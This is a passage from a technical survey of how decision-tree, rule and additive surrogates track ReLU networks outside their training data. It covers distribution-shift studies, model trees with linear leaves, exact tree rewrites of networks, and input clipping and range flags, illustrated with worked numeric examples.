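$$\mu_Q - \mu_P = \sum_l \big[\,Q(l)\, m_Q(l) - P(l)\, m_P(l)\,\big].$$

If the network's average output within each leaf stays the same, any change in its overall average comes from inputs moving between leaves. The tree's splits can then explain the change, for example as a rise in the share of applicants who are employed. If the averages within the leaves change, the tree leaves part of the overall change unexplained.

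To separate the effect of changes in the split probabilities from that of changes in the leaf averages, Bewley and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide a total among several causes. They switch the probabilities from their old to their new values one split at a time, and switch all the leaf averages together in one step. A cause's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders of switching. The unexplained share is the absolute Shapley value of the leaf averages divided by the absolute total shift.

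The running example shows how this relates to extrapolation. The network is $\max(0, x - 4)$, and the tree has thresholds at 4 and 7. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the new ones from 0 to 20.

| Leaf | Share of old inputs | Share of new inputs | Network's old average | Network's new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 4$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| $4 < x \le 7$ | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
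| $x > 7$ | 0.30 | 0.65 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The network's average prediction rises by 4.6, from 1.8 to 6.4. The Shapley calculation assigns 2.32 of this rise to the changed average in the last leaf, so the unexplained share is about 50%. The original surrogate still predicts 4.5 in that leaf and averages 3.15 on the new inputs, so it misses 3.25 of the rise, or 71%. The unexplained share is lower because the Shapley calculation averages over all orders of the changes, including orders in which the last leaf still has its old, smaller share of inputs.

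Bewley and colleagues found that growing the tree in the usual way can leave much of the shift unexplained, even when the tree has access to both samples. They trained a network to predict diabetes and compared patients with low and high family risk. The share of patients the network classified as diabetic was 0.083 higher in the high-risk group. An ordinary ten-leaf surrogate tree left 73% of that difference unexplained. When they chose splits that made the network's average output in each leaf as similar as possible across the two groups, the unexplained share fell to 8.1%.

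A larger test compared pairs of states and years in US census records, with 50 pairs for each of five prediction tasks. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and the trees had eight leaves. The average unexplained share was below 6%. A very small tree can therefore often account for a change in a ReLU network's average prediction between real populations.

This result is more favourable to surrogate trees than those of Lakkaraju and colleagues, but it comes from an easier test, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. A tree that was 3 too high on half of the inputs and 3 too low on the other half would have exactly the right average prediction. Bewley and colleagues also trained each network and grew each tree on data from both populations, so neither model had to extrapolate to an unseen population.

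Their method would have trouble with a region that contains only new data. They require inputs from both samples at every split because the probabilities are otherwise undefined. The tree therefore can't subdivide a region without old inputs, so it has to represent the network's sloping output there with a single average, however much new data the region contains.

### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

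Simplified models that are neither trees nor additive models can also lose fidelity under shift. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers, which are networks that process sequences. Attention selects which earlier items a transformer uses by comparing a vector for the current position, called a query, with vectors for the earlier positions, called keys. The study simplified these vectors and checked how often the simplified network made the same prediction as the original.

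They first trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket. They then simplified the second attention layer in one of three ways:

- They projected the keys and queries onto the few directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
- They grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with its nearest cluster centre, much as a tree replaces all the outputs in a leaf with one value.
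- They made the layer attend only to the single earlier bracket with the highest score. This version uses no data.

The simplified network, using only four directions, agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unseen patterns, the original network was still nearly perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. Clustering caused a similar drop in agreement. Unlike the comparison between two states, this test includes new sequences with familiar patterns, so overfitting to particular training sequences cannot explain the gap.

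Simplified copies of the network underestimated or overestimated its accuracy on sequences with deeper nesting than in training, depending on the simplification. The original network was about 75% accurate on these sequences. A version with eight directions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The version that attends to a single bracket did slightly better than the original.

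Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the transformers on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the original and simplified networks was consistently lower on the new languages. It fell most when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one part of the attention mechanism reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

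However, they found no clear loss on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. They suggest that code written by people contains clues besides the nesting that indicate which bracket comes next. The same kind of shift can therefore cause a severe loss in an artificial task but not in a realistic one.

One possible explanation is that simplification keeps the features that vary most inside the network, which need not be the ones that matter on new inputs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden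 layer. A plot of the two main directions of variation separated the inputs by the easy property and showed almost no trace of the hard one.

A copy that kept only those two directions would lose the hard property. If that property rarely affected predictions on the training data, the copy would still have high fidelity there but would fail once the property became important. Lampinen and colleagues did not test simplified networks under shift, so this link remains a hypothesis. For clustering, a simpler possible explanation is that the clusters came from sequences at most ten levels deep, so deeper brackets had no cluster of their own. Friedman and colleagues expect that including deeper sequences when forming the clusters might help.

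### Fidelity as the shift grows

None of these studies plots the numerical gap between a tree, rule or additive surrogate and a ReLU network against distance from the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues came closest, in synthetic tests where they plotted the percentage drop in label agreement against the size of the shift. They drew 5,000 inputs with two to ten normally distributed features, trained a five-layer network, fitted the surrogates, then changed the correlations, means or variances of the features. They averaged each curve over 100 runs.

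MUSE lost the most fidelity under all three kinds of change. When the correlations changed, LIME and SHAP lost almost as much, while the ROPE surrogates lost less than 10%. When the means changed, LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE, and MUSE lost fidelity even after small shifts.

Small shifts in the mean involve little extrapolation. Among 5,000 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the mean by one standard deviation puts only about 0.4% of a feature's new values above that maximum, while raising it by four puts about 62% above it. The early part of MUSE's curve must therefore mainly reflect poor copying inside the training range.

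Lakkaraju and colleagues also assigned the training labels at random. The network could only memorise them, which probably made its decision boundary irregular and hard to copy with a few rules. Networks trained on labels that follow a real pattern may be easier to copy near the data.

Farther from the training data, label agreement does not measure the gap between the models' outputs. A ReLU network and a rule set each typically predict the same class everywhere far enough along a ray, so as every feature's mean shifts farther, their agreement in a single run tends to either 0% or 100%. The average over many runs tends to the share of runs in which the two final classes happen to match.

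If that share were one half and the original fidelity were 0.75, the plotted drop would level off at 33%, no matter how far the models' scores diverged.

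## Surrogates built to continue linearly

A tree with a linear function in each leaf, instead of a constant, can extrapolate linearly outside the training data. Additive models with linear tails and regression-enhanced forests also extrapolate linearly, but a tree with linear leaves can have a different slope in each outer region, as a ReLU network can.

### Trees with linear leaves

The usual name for such a tree is a model tree. The best-known algorithms are M5, from the early 1990s, and its successor Cubist, which presents the model as if-then rules with a linear formula in each. The formula comes from a linear regression on the training rows that reach the leaf. The outermost leaf has no outer limit, so its formula also applies far beyond the data. (Cubist has a setting that limits how far predictions can go beyond the training values. With such a limit, the tail eventually becomes flat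 again.)

Let $\beta$ be the network's slope beyond the data and $b$ the slope of the outer leaf in the same direction. If the network exceeds the surrogate by $d$ at the edge of the data, the gap at a distance $s$ beyond it is

$$|d + (\beta - b)\,s|.$$

A constant leaf has $b = 0$, so with $\beta = 1$ and $d = 0$ its gap at $s = 100$ is 100. A surrogate with $b = 0.95$ has a gap of 5 at the same point. Its gap grows 20 times more slowly but still eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

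The network's outputs contain no noise, so if the network is linear across an outer leaf, a regression on a few inputs that vary in every direction recovers its coefficients exactly. If the leaf contains a bend, the slope is usually wrong, and some methods of choosing thresholds make a bend likely. In their stochastic threshold model trees, Numata and Tanaka look for thresholds that minimise the squared error around each leaf's average, as a random forest does, and fit the lines afterwards. Choosing thresholds to suit the lines would require new regressions for every candidate threshold.

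For the running example, $\max(0, x - 4)$ with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best single threshold by this criterion is 6.27, although the network bends at 4. The table compares constant and linear leaves for a tree split only at 6.27.

| $x$ | Network | Constant leaves | Linear leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 0.41 | −30.43 |
| −10 | 0 | 0.41 | −3.52 |
| 20 | 16 | 4.14 | 16 |
| 100 | 96 | 4.14 | 96 |

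The right-hand leaf lies entirely on the sloping part of the network, so it matches the network at every distance. The left-hand leaf contains the bend, and its line has a slope of 0.30 where the network is flat. Linear leaves therefore remove the growing gap on the right but create one on the left, where the gap for constant leaves stays at 0.41. The $R^2$ of 0.97 between 0 and 10 does not reflect the growing gap on the left. With the threshold at 4, the linear-leaf tree would match the network everywhere.

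The surrogate's slope can also be wrong because the network's slope changes again beyond the data or because features are correlated. If two features are equal in every row of a leaf, the regression determines only the sum of their coefficients, not each one individually.

With a single feature, an analyst can query the network far outside the data and add one leaf at each end that uses the network's final linear function. These two leaves keep the gap between the surrogate and the network bounded at every distance.

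### Splits on weighted sums

With several features, linear leaves may not be enough if each split tests only one feature. Far along a ray on which every feature changes, the leaf that such a tree reaches depends only on which features rise and which fall, so the tree uses one linear function for each combination. When $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls, for example, the network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ eventually has a positive slope if $x_1$ changes faster and zero slope if $x_2$ does. A single linear function cannot reproduce both cases. The best coefficients, $2/3$ for $x_1$ and $1/3$ for $x_2$, still give a slope that is wrong by $1/3$ along $(1, -1)$, and by nearly as much in directions close to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. A tree that splits on $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ can copy this network exactly with two linear leaves.

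*Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) proposes a method for learning splits of this kind. Each split compares two linear functions of the features, $a$ and $b$. With one split, the tree can output the larger of the two, which is the same as a linear function plus one ReLU unit:

$$\max(a, b) = a + \max(0,\, b - a).$$

A tree of depth $k$ has at most $2^k$ linear pieces. The paper argues from this identity that such trees have expressive power similar to that of ReLU networks. In a deeper tree, the leaves on either side of a split can give different values there, so the tree's output can jump, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous. The tree's slopes still come from the fitting data, so they can be wrong for the reasons above.

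There is little evidence that linear leaves improve extrapolation on real data. Numata and Tanaka predicted how well chemical compounds dissolve in water and found no significant overall improvement in accuracy, although the prediction for one compound improved notably. They left out the most unusual 4 to 14 of the 387 test compounds in each split, for which the form of the tail probably matters most. They also measured accuracy on the true target, not fidelity to a network.

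Linear leaves make a tree harder to read. With ten features, a tree with eight linear leaves has 88 coefficients and intercepts to read, instead of eight constants. Linear leaves can also prevent the use of other explanation tools. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (März and Rasul, 2024) reports that version 4.6.0 of the boosted-tree library LightGBM cannot compute SHAP values for trees with linear leaves. The paper's alternative keeps constant leaves but uses the trees to predict the coefficients of a forecasting equation, such as one that multiplies a shop's recent sales by a factor. The forecast can then exceed all past sales. But if recent sales stay fixed and only the trees' inputs move away from the training data, the coefficients become constant, and so does the forecast.

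### Rewriting the network as a tree

An analyst can read the slopes from the network's weights instead of fitting them. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) presents the resulting tree as an exact equivalent of the network.

The first split tests whether the first hidden unit is active by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The tree then tests the other units in the first layer. On each path, the results determine which of these units are active, so the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of the original features, and the tree can test that layer's units in the same way. After the last hidden unit, a single linear function remains, which becomes the leaf.

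For example, the network $2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ has two hidden units, which give the tree the tests $x > 0$ and $x > 1$. The tree predicts $0$ if both tests fail, $2x$ if only the first holds, and $x + 1$ if both hold. The fourth combination, $x > 1$ without $x > 0$, cannot occur. At $x = 30$, this tree predicts 31, as the network does, whereas the earlier tree with four constant leaves predicts 3.625.

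The copy matches the network on every possible input because each input follows the path for its own active units and no step approximates. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves it for networks with a single linear or logistic output.

Aytekin claims the equivalence for any activation function. However, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* that a smooth activation such as tanh must first be approximated by linear pieces, and that using more pieces makes the tree exponentially larger.

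### The size of an exact copy

The tree for a network with $N$ hidden units can have up to $2^N$ leaves, one for each combination of active and inactive units. With 20 units, that is more than a million leaves. Many of these combinations never occur, but the tree can still have far too many leaves to read.

In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) extracted the linear function for each combination of active units that occurred in the training data. One of their networks predicted credit risk from 35 features, using four hidden layers of 40 units. Its roughly 7,900 training rows produced 7,423 different linear functions, nearly one per row. Each function has 35 coefficients and an intercept, so the full list contains 267,228 numbers, while the network has 6,401 weights and biases. Vidal and Ferry describe simplicity as a widely used practical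 proxy for transparency, and by that standard the list of functions is less transparent than the network.

A single one of these functions also cannot summarize the whole network. One network classified points from two noisy concentric circles. The functions from its five largest regions had AUCs from 0.74 to 0.92 on the points in their own regions, but about 0.50 on the whole training set, which is no better than guessing.

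Copies of smaller networks are more manageable. A network for home loans, with two layers of five units, had 1,024 possible combinations of active and inactive units, but only 62 of the corresponding regions contained training data. Sudjianto and colleagues then merged similar regions and fitted a new linear model to the true outcomes in each group. Three groups remained, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. On the credit-risk data, merging left an average of 1.55 groups over 100 repetitions, with an AUC of 0.805 compared with 0.800 for the network. On the concentric circles, merging lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

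However, merging makes the surrogate inexact. The merged models have different slopes from the network, so the gap between their outputs and the network's can again grow without limit. For the credit-risk data, the results support replacing the network with a logistic regression more than they support using one to explain the network.

Another option is to simplify the network before copying it, though the copy then exactly matches the simplified network rather than the original. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) penalises the network's weights so that fewer regions form. On the concentric circles, this left slightly more than ten non-trivial linear functions, compared with 530 functions in the network of Sudjianto and colleagues.

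Monke and colleagues call their exact trees too complex to understand, and they summarise the trees by feature importance. One of their measures averages each feature's coefficient over all regions that contain data. In the running example, the two regions have slopes 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5, which is the wrong slope in both tails.

### Exact copies with missing branches

Monke and colleagues save memory by building only the branches that occur in the data. Even so, they estimate that the tree for a network with 10,000 hidden units would need 31 to 630 gigabytes, based on extrapolation from smaller networks. The pruned tree is exact on the data used to build it, but an input far outside that data may require a branch the tree lacks. Sudjianto and colleagues' method has the same limitation because it extracts no linear functions for regions without training data.

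When an input needs a missing leaf, the analyst can compute it from the network. Running the network on that input shows which units are active, and the weights then give the linear function. Far enough along a ray, this function has exactly the network's asymptotic slope. Because this step needs the network, the pruned tree cannot replace it outside the data. Removing only the branches that no input can reach would let the tree work without the network, but would take much more time and memory.

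### Clipping inputs to the training range

Instead of giving the surrogate a slope, an analyst can remove the network's slope beyond the data. Clipping replaces any feature value outside the training range with the nearest value inside it:

$$c_j(x) = \min\big(\max(x_j,\, l_j),\, u_j\big),$$

where $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the smallest and largest training values of feature $j$. If both models receive the clipped input, the gap at any point equals the gap at some point inside the training range. It therefore stays bounded at every distance, whereas ROPE's worst-case fitting covers only shifts up to a chosen size.

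Clipping has no effect on a tree whose thresholds all lie inside the training range, so only the network changes. In the running example, the clipped network outputs 6 instead of 16 at $x = 20$. Its gap from the three-leaf tree falls from 11.5 to 1.5 and stays there for all larger $x$. Clipping can also change a rule list's predictions. The list that defaults to 1.5 above $x = 10$ predicts 4.5 there after clipping.

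A bounded gap can still be large, because clipping can create combinations of values that never occur in the data. Suppose two features both range from 0 to 10 and are equal in every training row. The network computes $5\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and the surrogate always predicts 0, so they agree on every training row. Clipping changes the input $(20, -5)$ to $(10, 0)$, where the network outputs 50.

Clipping barely affects readability, since the reader needs only two limits per feature. Its main drawback is that the network can no longer follow a trend beyond the data, even where its straight line would have been correct. The clipped network must also be the one that makes the decisions. If an analyst clips inputs only when comparing the two models, fidelity can look high even though the network in use is unclipped and still extrapolates linearly.

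None of the surrogate studies described above tested clipping. The closest evidence comes from the weather-forecasting competition. Binning the inputs there, which removes the slope as clipping does, made almost no difference to the networks' scores.

In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) change the network itself to make its output piecewise constant. They build the new networks from the derivatives of ReLU networks, which are constant within each linear region, and prove that the new networks are equivalent to decision trees. These networks therefore have an exact surrogate with constant leaves, but $M$ hidden units can represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, so the surrogate can again be too large to read.

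### Withholding the explanation

With a range flag, the analyst stores the training range with the surrogate and withholds the explanation whenever a feature lies outside that range. This leaves both models unchanged. In a rule list, the range check can be the first rule.

Flagged inputs receive no explanation, and with many features a strict flag can exclude a sizeable share of ordinary new rows, such as the 18% in the earlier example with 100 features. A margin can reduce this share, because most of these rows are only just outside the range. If the gap is $d$ at the edge and grows by $|\beta|$ per unit, an analyst who tolerates a gap of $D$ can allow a margin of $(D - d)/|\beta|$. In the running example, tolerating a gap of 2 extends the explanation from $x = 10$ to $x = 10.5$.

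A range flag misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Numata and Tanaka used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data and can detect such combinations. It placed an average of 87 of the 387 test compounds (22%) outside the boundary, even though these compounds were a random sample from the same data set. This share depends on the support vector machine's settings, and the boundary is harder to explain than a list of minimum and maximum values.

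A missing branch in a pruned exact tree could also serve as a flag, but it can be far too sensitive. In the credit-risk network, at least 6,950 of the roughly 7,900 training rows must have had a unique combination of active units. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of such rows as the probability that a new row has an unseen combination. Here that probability is at least 88%, so most ordinary applicants would be flagged and receive no explanation.

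The most direct check is to run both models on the input and withhold the explanation if their outputs differ by more than $D$. This takes little extra computation when the network is already making the decision, and it also catches inputs inside the training range where the surrogate copies the network poorly. However, the outputs can match by coincidence. The earlier rule list's default of 5 equals its network's output at $x = 4$, just outside the training range. Someone using the rule list there would expect increasing $x$ to have no effect, but the network's output would rise by 1 per unit. A range flag would withhold the explanation in this case.
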